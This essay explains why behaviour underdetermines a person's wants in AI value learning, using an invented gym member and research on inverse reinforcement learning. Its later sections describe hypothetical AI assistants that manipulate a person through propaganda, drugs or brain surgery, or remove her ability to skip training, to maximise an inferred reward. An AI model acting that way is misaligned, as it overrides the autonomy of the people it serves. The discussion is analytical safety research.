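# Why predicting a person well does not show what the person wants

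## One person, many models that predict her

Value learning is a line of research in artificial intelligence (AI) that tries to build systems that can work out what people want and act on it. Nobody can observe a want directly, so a system has to infer wants from what a person does and says, and for that it needs a model of the person. But several quite different models can predict the same person about equally well while disagreeing about what she wants, or about whether wants are involved at all. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

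Many models can easily predict the same person, as an invented example shows. Ana belongs to a gym. She goes mostly on Monday and Thursday evenings, and less often after a long day at work. Her phone reminds her on those two days, and her membership renews every month until she cancels it. An observer has a record of which evenings she went and tries to predict whether she will go on future ones.

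### Six models of the same evenings

The most detailed model treats Ana as body chemistry. It tracks her blood sugar, her hormones and the firing of her nerve cells, down to single molecules if necessary, and computes from these where her body will be at seven o'clock. In principle no model could predict her better, though nobody can actually take the measurements or finish the computation. None of the model's variables represents a want, such as wanting to be fit.

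A much simpler model uses the calendar. It predicts that Ana will visit on Mondays and Thursdays, and lowers the odds as the days pass since her last visit. A similar approach works on real gym records. In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) applied a machine-learning method to more than 12 million observations of gym attendance to find what best predicted each member's visits. According to *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, a Caltech news item on the same work, the time since the last visit was an important predictor for 76 percent of members, and 69 percent were more likely to come on the same days of the week. Neither of these variables is a want. Buyalskaya and colleagues also found that the more predictable members responded less to a programme meant to increase attendance, which fits the idea that a habit continues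 even when the reward changes. But a woman who very much wants to be fit and is free only on Mondays and Thursdays would leave the same pattern in the log, so the calendar model's success does not show that Ana wants nothing.

An agential model predicts a system by treating it as something that has beliefs and wants and acts on them. The simplest agential model of Ana gives her one want, to be fit, and one belief, that the gym will make her fit. In this model, she goes when the gain looks worth the effort. In an ordinary week, the model may predict no better than the calendar does. The two differ when something changes, such as the gym closing for repairs. The agential model then predicts that she will go running or look for another gym, while the calendar doesn't predict what she will do instead.

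Another model gives Ana two drives, one to get fit and one to rest, and the stronger one determines what she does each evening. This explains the Thursdays she misses after long days at work. Unlike the model with a single want, it also predicts that on a Sunday Ana may try to commit herself for the week, for instance by promising to meet a friend at the gym. The wants in this model belong to the drives, which leaves open whether Ana herself wants anything.

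The observer could also model Ana and her phone's reminders as a single unit. The phone buzzes and Ana goes to the gym; if she stays on the sofa, it buzzes again. In this model, the want to be fit, if there is one, belongs to the pair. With the phone off, Ana might look like someone who prefers the sofa. Reminders may often have little effect, though. In the controlled evaluation *Digital Nudges Among New Gym Members*, WhatsApp messages did not increase weekly visits. For people like those members, adding the phone to the model would hardly improve its predictions.

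In the largest of the six models, the agent is the gym company, so the want in the model is the company's and not Ana's. The company wants revenue, and it steers its members through prices, contracts and sales talk. There is evidence that such steering could be profitable. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat fee of more than $70 a month came 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Over a whole membership, they gave up about $600 in savings. Their contract renewed itself until they cancelled, and 87 of the 97 clubs that the two economists surveyed around Boston offered this type of contract. The company model predicts Ana's continued payments as a result of the contract, while a model of Ana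 alone needs a special explanation for them.

### Level, boundary, and the split inside the agent

The six models differ in three respects that are easy to confuse. One is the level of abstraction, which is how coarse a description is. A description may be about particles, cells, habits, persons or institutions. Another is the system boundary, which separates what a model counts as the agent from what it counts as surroundings. These two vary independently. An observer who draws the boundary at Ana's skin can describe her as chemistry, as a routine or as a person with aims. An observer who keeps to the level of beliefs and wants can draw the boundary around a drive inside her, around Ana, around Ana and her phone, or around a company with all its staff.

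The want that best predicts the behaviour of a system of several people need not be the want of anyone in it. A gym company may behave as if it wanted members who pay and stay away, even if all its trainers hope to see their clients healthy. Half of the members whom DellaVigna and Malmendier studied held corporate memberships, for which the employer paid part of the fee. An observer could also model the employer as the agent, wanting healthy staff or an attractive list of benefits, and treat the attendance log as the outcome of that want.

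Suppose the observer has decided to treat Ana, bounded by her skin, as a person who wants things. The observer must still decide how far her beliefs, wants and errors each explain her behaviour. If she skips her Thursday exercise session, she may not care much about fitness. She may care but believe that one session makes no difference. Or she may care and know that it does, but have had a lapse. Researchers formalise this as choosing a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which is the rule that turns those wants into behaviour, including mistakes.

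DellaVigna and Malmendier faced this problem when they compared eight findings with eight explanations. Some explanations concern wants, such as a dislike of paying by the visit or a preference for a contract that commits people to going. Others concern beliefs, such as people overestimating how often they will go and how promptly they will cancel. One is forgetting, and another is pressure from the sales staff, which places part of the cause outside the member. Two of the findings fit all eight explanations, but others fit fewer. Members predicted 9.5 visits a month when the actual figure was 4.17, and only the explanations in which people overestimate themselves account for that gap. DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence as the simplest explanation, but they accept that persuasion by employees could also explain most of the findings.

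A field experiment with 1,292 members of a fitness facility shows how differently a single choice can be interpreted. In *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered participants a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they came to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next month. The conditional offer can never pay more than the unconditional one, yet 64 percent chose it when the condition was 8 visits, 49 percent at 12 and 32 percent at 16. Economists usually interpret this choice to mean that a person wants to go, foresees her own weakness and wants to be held to going, which is roughly the model with two drives.

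But the researchers had also offered participants $80 for going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 28 and 34 percent accepted, and the people who accepted contracts to go more were the most likely to accept contracts to go less. The two-drives model could explain this by matching each contract to a different drive, but Carrera and colleagues argue that many participants misjudged what the contracts were worth or did what they thought the experimenters wanted. They rule out simple confusion between the two kinds of offer. In support of their account, when they gave participants information that corrected overoptimistic forecasts of their own attendance, take-up of contracts to go more fell by 7 percentage points. Participants did show a want for more exercise in another way, since they were willing to pay between $0.83 and $2.10 to get themselves to make one extra visit. On this account,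 the apparent want in the contract choices is partly a mistake, which nobody could have detected from the original offers alone.

### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of how one thing can be predicted in several ways. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies, which he calls stances. Someone taking the physical stance predicts a system's behavior from what it is made of, the forces acting on it and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance ignores what the system is made of and assumes it will behave as designed. For example, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction fails and one has to return to the physical stance.

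The intentional stance is a step further from the machinery. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward as needed. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's essay written with AI in mind, compares the stances using a housekeeping robot. The physical model describes the robot in terms of gears and other components, the design model in terms of things like the processor and the memory, and the intentional model in terms of beliefs, desires and goals.

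An observer who predicts Ana from her chemistry takes the physical stance. Predicting her from her weekly routine is roughly the design stance, since the observer expects the routine to run as usual and does not ask what it is for. In each of the other four models, the observer takes the intentional stance towards a different thing.

Dennett considers the objection that the intentional stance works on anything. One could describe the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and this would correctly predict that it stays put. He replies that the description adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance gives predictions that one could get in no other practicable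 way.

Dennett argues that wants are more than a crutch for observers who can't do the physics. He uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict every human movement from the particles alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict each motion of his fingers on the telephone. Unless they also see him as an agent, they miss that countless other motions, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. That pattern is real, but physics alone does not show it. Similarly, Ana might walk to the gym, cycle or take the bus, and an observer who had only her trajectory would not see what these evenings have in common. For Dennett, an observer is free to choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it then works is an objective fact.

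He accepts that two rival schemes of interpretation may do about equally well for one person, and better than any others, and that the presence of one pattern does not rule out the other. He calls this possibility theoretically important but, for human beings, "practically negligible", because people are so richly connected to the world. One could disconnect a simple thermostat from its boiler and use it to regulate the water in a tank, so its states might as well be about water as about heat. A person plugged into a different environment in that way would notice and change.

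This is a good argument about what Ana's beliefs are about, and it leaves little doubt that she has a gym in mind when she packs her bag. It helps much less in deciding whether she missed a Thursday because of a weak want, a false belief or a lapse, and even less in deciding whether to treat Ana or Ana with her phone as the agent. Dennett grants that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, the strategy gives no stable answer and there may be no fact of the matter. He treats these as degenerate cases, but in the gym records it is ordinary for people to misjudge themselves month after month and keep paying for it.

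Asking Ana what she wants adds evidence but still leaves a choice between models of her. Her forecast of her own visits may be out by a factor of two, as the members' forecasts were. Language also makes people state their wants more precisely than they hold them. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. Similarly, if Ana says she wants to train three times a week, she may have given a number only because the question called for one. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* further suggests that the beliefs and desires people find in themselves come from parts of the mind taking the intentional stance towards other parts. If so, Ana's own report is another model of Ana, though she is unusually well placed to make it.

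### How the environment changes the want

*Humans aren't agents*, by Charlie Steiner, who writes on value learning, also starts with a thermostat, which one can model as wanting the house to be at a set temperature. If someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing to unblock them. It now behaves as if it wanted only the ground floor at that temperature. One can repair the model to cover both situations, but each repair makes the description more concrete and less like that of an agent, until it is about input voltages and an output signal and the word "want" adds nothing.

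Steiner thinks people are like this too. In the environment of his distant ancestors, he would act like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If crisps are within reach, he eats those instead, so the model has to become "wants things that taste good". If he were given heroin, only anatomy and chemistry would predict what he did next. In his view, no level in this series contains his true values. For Ana, the change might be an app that awards points for steps. If she dropped the gym and walked in circles around her flat, an observer would have to revise "wants to be fit" to something like "wants to see a number rise", which fits her old evenings equally well.

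In the comments on *Humans aren't agents*, a reader objects that the intentional level is privileged after all, because in practice people cannot predict complex human behaviour without it. Steiner answers that a model might replace "wants" with several psychological parts that reinforce or oppose each other depending on circumstances. Such a model might even reproduce what people say about wanting, though no single part of it represented a want. The reader replies that it would help little in predicting people cleverer than oneself. From the intentional stance, anyone can predict that the chess champion Garry Kasparov will beat a random opponent, without being able to predict his moves and with far less computation than he puts into the game. The reader's point explains why people use the intentional stance, but it doesn't show which of several agential models to use.

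### Why a want does not attach to one object

So far the observer has been free to move between models, but a capable AI would favour one. Steiner calls the world-model with which an AI best predicts the world its *native ontology*. The categories in that model may be particles, or learned features that no human has a word for, and nothing guarantees that "wants" is among them.

The programmer cannot simply leave that world-model as it is, mark one object in it as Ana, declare that this object has desires, and let the AI fill in what they are. Steiner (2019) explains why in *The AI is the model*. Suppose the AI must represent that Ana wants to go to the gym. What she wants is not a particular state of the native ontology. In her plans, "the gym" is a place to exercise, with opening hours and a changing room, rather than a set of coordinates or a quantity of steel and rubber. "Go" covers walking,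 cycling and taking the bus, but not being carried there asleep. Steiner says "abstraction is contagious" because the model can represent this want only if it describes the action and the place at the same level, and in the same terms, as it describes Ana.

He compares this to what the biologist Jakob von Uexküll called the *umwelt*, the world as a given organism models it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb on and warm-blooded mammals, which the tick detects by a certain smell and temperature. A model of what the tick is after has to include those categories, even though a zoologist's map of the tick's meadow would not. Likewise, a model of what Ana wants has to include the world as she models it.

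Steiner allows that an AI with a complete understanding of humans might, in principle, translate each of Ana's wants back into a condition on particles. The result would have to rank whole histories of the world, because human wants concern duration and change as well as momentary states. Ana, for example, wants to become fitter and then stay that way. Such a ranking would be far too large to build or use. The argument therefore rules out treating a want as a small label that one can attach to one item in a physical model and read off later.

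Many methods for learning what a person wants assume that the data come from an agent. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, the AI treats the behaviour it observes as the actions of a human partner who knows the goal, and tries to help. Strictly, though, the entire universe produces the AI's observations. The AI can model only part of the universe in detail, and nothing in the data guarantees that the part it treats as the agent will coincide with a human being.

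In the gyms that DellaVigna and Malmendier studied, members dropped a card into a basket at the front desk, and an employee swiped it while they exercised. Firms that subsidised memberships received regular attendance reports, which gave the gym a reason to record visits accurately or, the economists note, possibly to record too many. Each log entry therefore depends on the member, the employee, the gym's dealings with the firm and the card reader. If an AI looked for the agent behind the entries and chose the gym, it would not have made a prediction error.

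### When the system acts on the want

Someone who only wants to forecast next week's attendance can use whichever model is easy to use and accurate enough. The choice of model matters more when someone acts on what it implies the person wants. DellaVigna and Malmendier provide a modest example. If people forecast their own behaviour correctly, the contracts they choose imply that monthly gym members go at least twice a week, but they go about half as often. An official who subsidised memberships to reduce obesity would therefore get little exercise for the money.

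An AI could go much further than an official. *What is ambitious value learning?* contrasts ambitious value learning with imitation, in which a system copies human behaviour and can at best match it. The ambitious version aims to learn a function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI which optimises it more capably than they can will make the world better for them than they could themselves. With imitation, a mistake about Ana's wants does little harm, since an assistant that copies her evenings will send her to the gym about as often as she goes now. An assistant that optimises has to go beyond her past behaviour. If it has inferred a single want for fitness, it may rearrange her work, meals and friendships around training, and treat her evenings on the sofa as errors to correct. If it has inferred two drives, it might protect some of those evenings, and if it has mistaken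 the gym company for the agent whose wants it is learning, it will help to keep her paying the company.

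## Why behaviour alone fits contradictory wants

The six models of Ana differ in some of their predictions about her evenings, so an observer with enough time could test some of them against each other. Suppose the observer has done so, has settled on Ana herself as the agent with wants, and has watched her for so long that nothing she does is surprising. Even then, the observer cannot work out what she wants from her behaviour without assuming something more about her. How many different sets of wants still fit her behaviour depends on what the observer is willing to assume.

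### Policy, planner and reward

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, and the probability of each next state after each action. Ana's *policy* is the rule for which action she takes in each state. For example, she trains on a free Monday and stays in after a long Thursday. Her reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and her planner is the process, including its mistakes, that turns those numbers into her policy.

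A planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π completely and has to infer R from it. Any pair (p, R) that produces π is *compatible* with Ana's behaviour.

### If the observer knows how she plans

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour. People who use it normally assume a planner, most simply a perfect one, and look for a reward function that makes the observed policy optimal. There are always many such functions. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention the extreme case of a reward that is the same everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. In 2000, in one of the earliest machine-learning treatments of the problem, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out a class of rewards that make a given policy optimal. They then chose the reward under which that policy beats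 the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, but nothing in the behaviour shows that it is the right one.

Cao and colleagues measure the ambiguity exactly for an agent that takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. Let v(s) be the total value that the agent can expect from state s onwards. The observer may write down any values at all for v, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed policy:

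f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, and λ sets how random its choices are. The discount factor γ is the weight of the next period relative to the present one. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. If Ana can be fit or unfit, and can train or rest, her reward function has four numbers. Her behaviour supplies only two, how often she trains when fit and how often when unfit, so two remain free.

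Behaviour alone does not show how to divide the reward between the present and the future. Ana may train because she enjoys the evening or because she will be fitter next month, and her attendance log would be the same either way. A change in her circumstances could reveal the difference. If an injury meant that training no longer made her fitter, she would keep going if she enjoyed the evenings and stop if she had trained for fitness. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, fixes the reward function up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same question with two or three experts who act in different environments and are assumed to share one reward function. An observer would therefore have to see Ana in several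 different circumstances, or watch other members too and assume that they want what she wants.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's classification of these ambiguities. Some are representational. Multiplying all of Ana's rewards by ten, or adding five to each, changes the numbers but not what she prefers. Others are experimental, and an observer can remove them by watching optimal behaviour across environments that together cover every way actions might lead to outcomes.

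Some of the remaining ambiguity does no harm. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a test for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. When several rewards fit a source of data equally well, the observer doesn't need to choose between them if they all lead to the same result in the task at hand.

One such case is potential shaping, which Ng and others described in 1999. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. The amount the agent gains on entering a state cancels the amount it loses on leaving, so over the whole future only −Φ of the starting state is left. The agent's actions can't change that amount, so its best policy stays the same in every environment.

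The ambiguity could start to matter when something impossible becomes possible. Using the same framework, Skalse and colleagues note that changing the reward for an impossible transition by any amount leaves the expected reward of every action the same. Ana's attendance therefore gives no evidence of how she would rate a pill that made her fit without exercise, as long as no such pill exists. If an AI invents one, it will need to know how she would rate it, which her past behaviour never constrained.

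These results also depend on the assumed planner being roughly right. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), the analyses by Ng and Russell, by Cao and colleagues and by Skalse and colleagues all assume exponential discounting, in which the weight of a reward falls by the same factor with each period of delay. Someone who discounts this way never decides on Sunday to train on Thursday and then changes her mind only because Thursday has come. Gym members often seem to change their minds like this, so a realistic observer has to infer the planner as well as what the person wants.

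### If the observer must infer the planner too

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the observer knows how the person plans. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore whatever reward function it receives and always return the observed policy. Ana's evenings are therefore compatible with wanting to be fit, wanting to be as unfit as possible, or having a passion for stamps. The theorem also has a converse, that for any planner that can produce the observed policy, some reward function makes it do so. An observer can therefore start from almost any theory of Ana's mistakes and find wants that fit it.

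Watching her in more environments no longer solves this, because the planner that returns her actual behaviour can return it in the new environments too.

They also ask how badly an AI could do if it had to act without knowing the reward. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy under a given reward function. Using a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and others, they show that whatever policy the AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret possible for any policy and reward function.

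Take the pair of reward function and policy with the greatest regret, and call the reward function R and the regret D. Suppose the AI's policy has regret x under R. Under −R, the best policy is at least as good as the one that was worst under R, so the AI's regret is at least D − x. Either x or D − x must be at least D/2. Since both R and −R are compatible with Ana's behaviour, watching her cannot rule out a regret of at least D/2.

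Most planners that fit the theorem are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three absurd but instructive pairs, which they call degenerate because each is just the observed policy rewritten as a planner and a reward.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake, and she wanted every Thursday she missed |
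| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She gets everything wrong, and wants the opposite of each thing she does |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward and returns her policy | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

A sensible account of Ana, with planner p and reward function R, also has an opposite that fits her behaviour equally well. The planner −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. If the sensible account is that Ana wants to be fit and sometimes lapses, the opposite account is that she wants to be unfit and mostly fails.

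Physicists don't worry when two theories make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's two authors, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but an engineer would get the same results with either. Two accounts of a person's wants can also predict the same behaviour, but an AI can act very differently depending on which one it maximises.

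A commenter on the post gives two examples. An AI might infer that a coffee drinker would rather not drink coffee and drinks it only because of some limitation. By similar reasoning, it might infer that people want heroin, because those who try it go on to seek it, and that everyone who abstains is making a mistake.

The ambiguity gets worse if the AI can also change how the person behaves. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an AI that can leave a person alone or use propaganda, drugs or brain surgery to push her into behaving as a perfect maximiser of some new reward function. Her behaviour afterwards fits two accounts. In one, she is still rational and now wants the new thing. In the other, she wants what she always wanted and the AI has overridden her.

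Suppose the AI gives the account with the new want only a small probability, ε. Its expected reward from interfering is ε times the value of satisfying the new want, plus 1 − ε times the value of the new behaviour under the old want. Since the AI chooses the new want, it can choose one that is very easy to satisfy and does little damage to the old one. The AI can also gain from interfering without introducing a new want. If Ana wants to be fit but often lapses, an assistant that maximises her reward function does better by making her unable to skip her Thursday exercise.

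### Whether simplicity can break the tie

Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler theory, is the usual way to break a tie between theories. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it favours the three degenerate pairs, even though these look like the contrived explanations it should remove. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

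Whatever the simplest pair compatible with Ana's policy is, applying its planner to its reward function yields the policy, so a few extra instructions turn a program for the pair into a program for the policy. A few more turn that into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, for example, these add a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. The program for each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the program for the simplest compatible pair by at most some constant, c. Two sign changes turn a sensible account into its mirror image, so the two are about equally simple.

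This argument depends on c being small, and c depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true account of Ana and every other account takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the few operations they use have short programs, but they accept that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. The size of c matters because a simplicity prior typically halves an account's probability for every extra bit. If c were ten bits, a sensible account could still be about a thousand times as probable as a degenerate one.

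The proof also leaves open how complex the sensible account is. If it is close to the minimum too, simplicity barely distinguishes it from the wrong accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is well above the minimum, in which case the razor would favour the wrong accounts. One of their reasons is that human bias is very detailed. In a study of anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on a judgement), the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to specify how strong the effect is in each of them, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

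Another reason is that people judge rationality differently. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, sometimes changing their minds when they hear an argument. An account of Ana's mistakes would therefore seem to include information about its writer that is not in her policy. The same variation might also mean that there is no single sensible account.

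NeurIPS published three reviews of an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). The most thorough reviewer objected that the no-free-lunch theorem (the bound on regret) had already appeared in a paper by Everitt and others. The authors replied that the earlier work was unrelated to inferring rewards. The reviewer was not persuaded and advised them to emphasize the simplicity argument. The final version credits Everitt and his co-authors with the bound.

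The same reviewer complained that the draft just assumed that the sensible account is complex. The reviewer also objected that the draft gave no upper limit for the constant c, so the degenerate pairs might be just some of an enormous number of fairly simple pairs. The authors' explanation of why the account should be complex convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score. In the final version, this claim appears as the conjecture. The paper defines c but still doesn't estimate it.

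Another reviewer thought the paper made strong claims with little evidence. It reports no experiment on people, and the reviewer wrote that existing methods already perform well enough, even though they don't guarantee finding the true reward. That is a fair defence of those methods if the goal is to copy someone who is good at a task. But every compatible pair reproduces Ana's behaviour perfectly, including the one in which she wants the opposite of everything she does, so imitating her well is no evidence of what she wants.

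Armstrong and Mindermann consider several other measures of simplicity. One counts running time as well as length. The greedy pair looks slow by this measure, because it has to run the policy once for each available action to find the best one. They answer that a slightly longer planner could detect when a reward has been built from a policy and run that policy directly, though they only sketch the proof. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost trivial. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a combination that uses the greedy pair in some of Ana's situations and the indifferent pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

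People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and that an AI would need those assumptions too.

### How beliefs trade off against utilities

Differences in how well people plan can make different wants produce the same behaviour. Differences in belief can do the same, even for someone who plans perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is improbable, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his manner, that he will. The two reward functions are exact negatives, and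 in both cases she acts rationally on her estimate.

Economists and statisticians have long struggled with a more exact version of this problem. They usually model a rational person as maximising expected utility. For each act, she multiplies the utility of its outcome in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then adds up the results. She chooses the act with the highest total. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to train and does not know whether training works for a body like hers. Here are two descriptions of her, with invented numbers.

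| | If training works | If it does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsure Ana**: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Train | 10 | −4 | 3 |
| Stay at home | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Confident Ana**: probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Train | 6.25 | −10 | 3 |
| Stay at home | 1.25 | 5 | 2 |

The confident Ana's utilities are the unsure Ana's multiplied by 0.625 in the first state and by 2.5 in the second. These factors are the old probabilities divided by the new ones (0.5/0.8 and 0.5/0.2), so each product of probability and utility stays the same, and every act Ana might consider keeps its expected utility. The same method works for any number of states and any new probabilities, as long as none of them is zero. Ana's choices among these acts therefore can't show whether she is the unsure Ana or the confident one.

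The difference matters to an assistant that knows more than Ana does. Suppose it has good medical evidence that training has a 60 percent chance of working for her. With the unsure Ana's utilities, training is worth 4.4 and staying at home is worth 2, so the assistant should send her to the gym. With the confident Ana's utilities, training is worth −0.25 and staying at home is worth 2.75, so it should let her rest.

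The usual solution is to assume that the utility of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs. An observer who assumes that an evening at home is worth the same to Ana whether or not training works will choose the unsure Ana, for whom it is worth 2 either way. But Ana might feel guilty about an evening at home only if training works, and then its value would differ between the states. *The shape of incomplete preferences* describes the assumption as "ultimately arbitrary and untestable", because her true utilities could vary in scale from state to state even if her preferences pass the standard test for state-independence. The classic definitions of a person's probabilities in terms of her choices, including the statistician Leonard Savage's, all depend on this assumption. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, among others, have examined the problem at length.

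*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler et al., 1983) derives probabilities and utilities together by adding what the person would prefer if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. These preferences must be consistent with her actual ones. In the example, the observer would ask Ana what she would do if she knew that training worked for 30, 50 or 70 percent of people like her. The unsure Ana would start choosing the gym once the figure passed about 43 percent, and the confident Ana only above 75 percent. This distinguishes the two, but it relies on answers to hypothetical questions rather than a record of what she does.

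### When the wants are already known

An observer who can change the odds may not need to ask the agent what it believes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems written for mathematicians, describes an agent that must choose between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which one will work. An experimenter varies the probability of that variable and notes where the agent switches from one treatment to the other. At that point, the two treatments must have equal expected utility. If the experimenter knows that the agent's goal is to cure the patient, this equality gives the agent's implicit estimates of how well the treatments work.

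Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt turned this method into a theorem in 2024. If an agent performs nearly optimally under a large enough family of such interventions, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the part of the environment that matters to its utility. The model's error approaches zero as the agent's performance approaches the optimum. Richens, Everitt and David Abel later proved that, for agents that pursue goals made up of many steps, the policy alone is enough to estimate the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. The estimates are more accurate for agents that can handle longer chains of sub-goals.

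Both theorems concern very capable agents. The 2024 theorem assumes further that the agent knows which intervention is in force and that its decision does not change the circumstances on which its utility depends. The extraction also relies on unlimited exact queries to the policy, and Levine lists as an open problem how many observations an experimenter would need if each showed only a single sampled action. Ana meets none of these conditions well, because her training changes her body and nobody can watch her through thousands of altered lives.

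Most importantly for Ana, the 2024 theorem assumes the agent's utility is known and recovers its model of the world, whereas an AI that serves her would have to find her utility. Levine, citing Armstrong and Mindermann, writes that recovering both from behaviour alone is impossible even in principle without further assumptions. Knowing the stated chance of success at which Ana changes her choice would help only if the observer also knew how she handles probabilities. If she starts going to the gym once the stated chance passes 43 percent, she may be the unsure Ana, or she may have the confident Ana's utilities and treat a stated 43 percent as if it were 75.

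## Choosing the model that predicts best for its size

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument assumes that the observer already knows everything Ana will do, so every account compatible with her behavior predicts her equally well and only simplicity can separate them. A real observer has perhaps a few hundred evenings of records, and some models predict these better than others. The observer could therefore choose the model that best balances accuracy and size, and conclude that Ana wants whatever this model represents her as wanting. Scientists weigh theories in a similar way. The proposal also suits AI, because developers already train AI systems to predict.

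### Wants inside a good predictor

One argument for relying on prediction is that wants have effects. Ana's wants help determine where she is at seven o'clock, what she buys and what she complains about to her friends. A model that predicts all of this in every circumstance has to reproduce whatever in her causes it. Even a simulation of every molecule in her body, with no variable for wanting to be fit, would do this, and her wants would exist in the simulated body just as they do in the real one. On this argument, every sufficiently good predictor of Ana contains her wants, whatever its format.

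A molecular simulation of a person is not yet enough to know what she wants. To use her wants as a goal for an AI, someone must specify which pattern in the simulation they are, and nobody knows how to do that. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest contains every tree but no list of which molecules belong to which tree. Supporters of the argument accept this, but think the hard part is finding the wants in the model, because the model will come to contain them as its predictions improve.

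They are hopeful because practical models are far smaller than the world they predict. Many neural networks trained on images contain a single unit, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees, although nobody programmed it in. Networks with different designs and training data develop such features, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one system. A plausible explanation is that "tree" summarises what matters at a distance and leaves out the rest, such as the position of each cell. A model with limited memory needs summaries like this because it can't simulate every molecule. Concepts that many different learners would arrive at for this reason are called natural abstractions.

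"A person who wants things" may be another such concept. Ana's friends, her employer and her gym all predict what she will do from a rough idea of what she wants, and none of them could do it from her chemistry. If training under a tight size limit produces a similar summary, her wants should be easy to find in a compact model. Penalising size would then keep the model simple and also push it towards describing people in terms of what they want.

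Evidence from image models gives this hope limited support. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found no correlation between how well a model performed and how easily people could make sense of its features. Models with broad, general-purpose training were harder to interpret than conventionally trained models of the same size. One explanation the researchers consider is that the general-purpose models develop "superhuman" features, which work well but match nothing a person would pick out. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and one of the most capable was also among the easiest to interpret. A feature could also be easy for a machine to locate even if it makes little sense to a person.

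*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) describes a direct search for something like wants in language models. The researchers took the lists of numbers a model uses to represent example texts, compressed them to a few dimensions, and tested whether a simple classifier could use those dimensions to sort the examples by human utility. Such a classifier needs examples that people have labelled.

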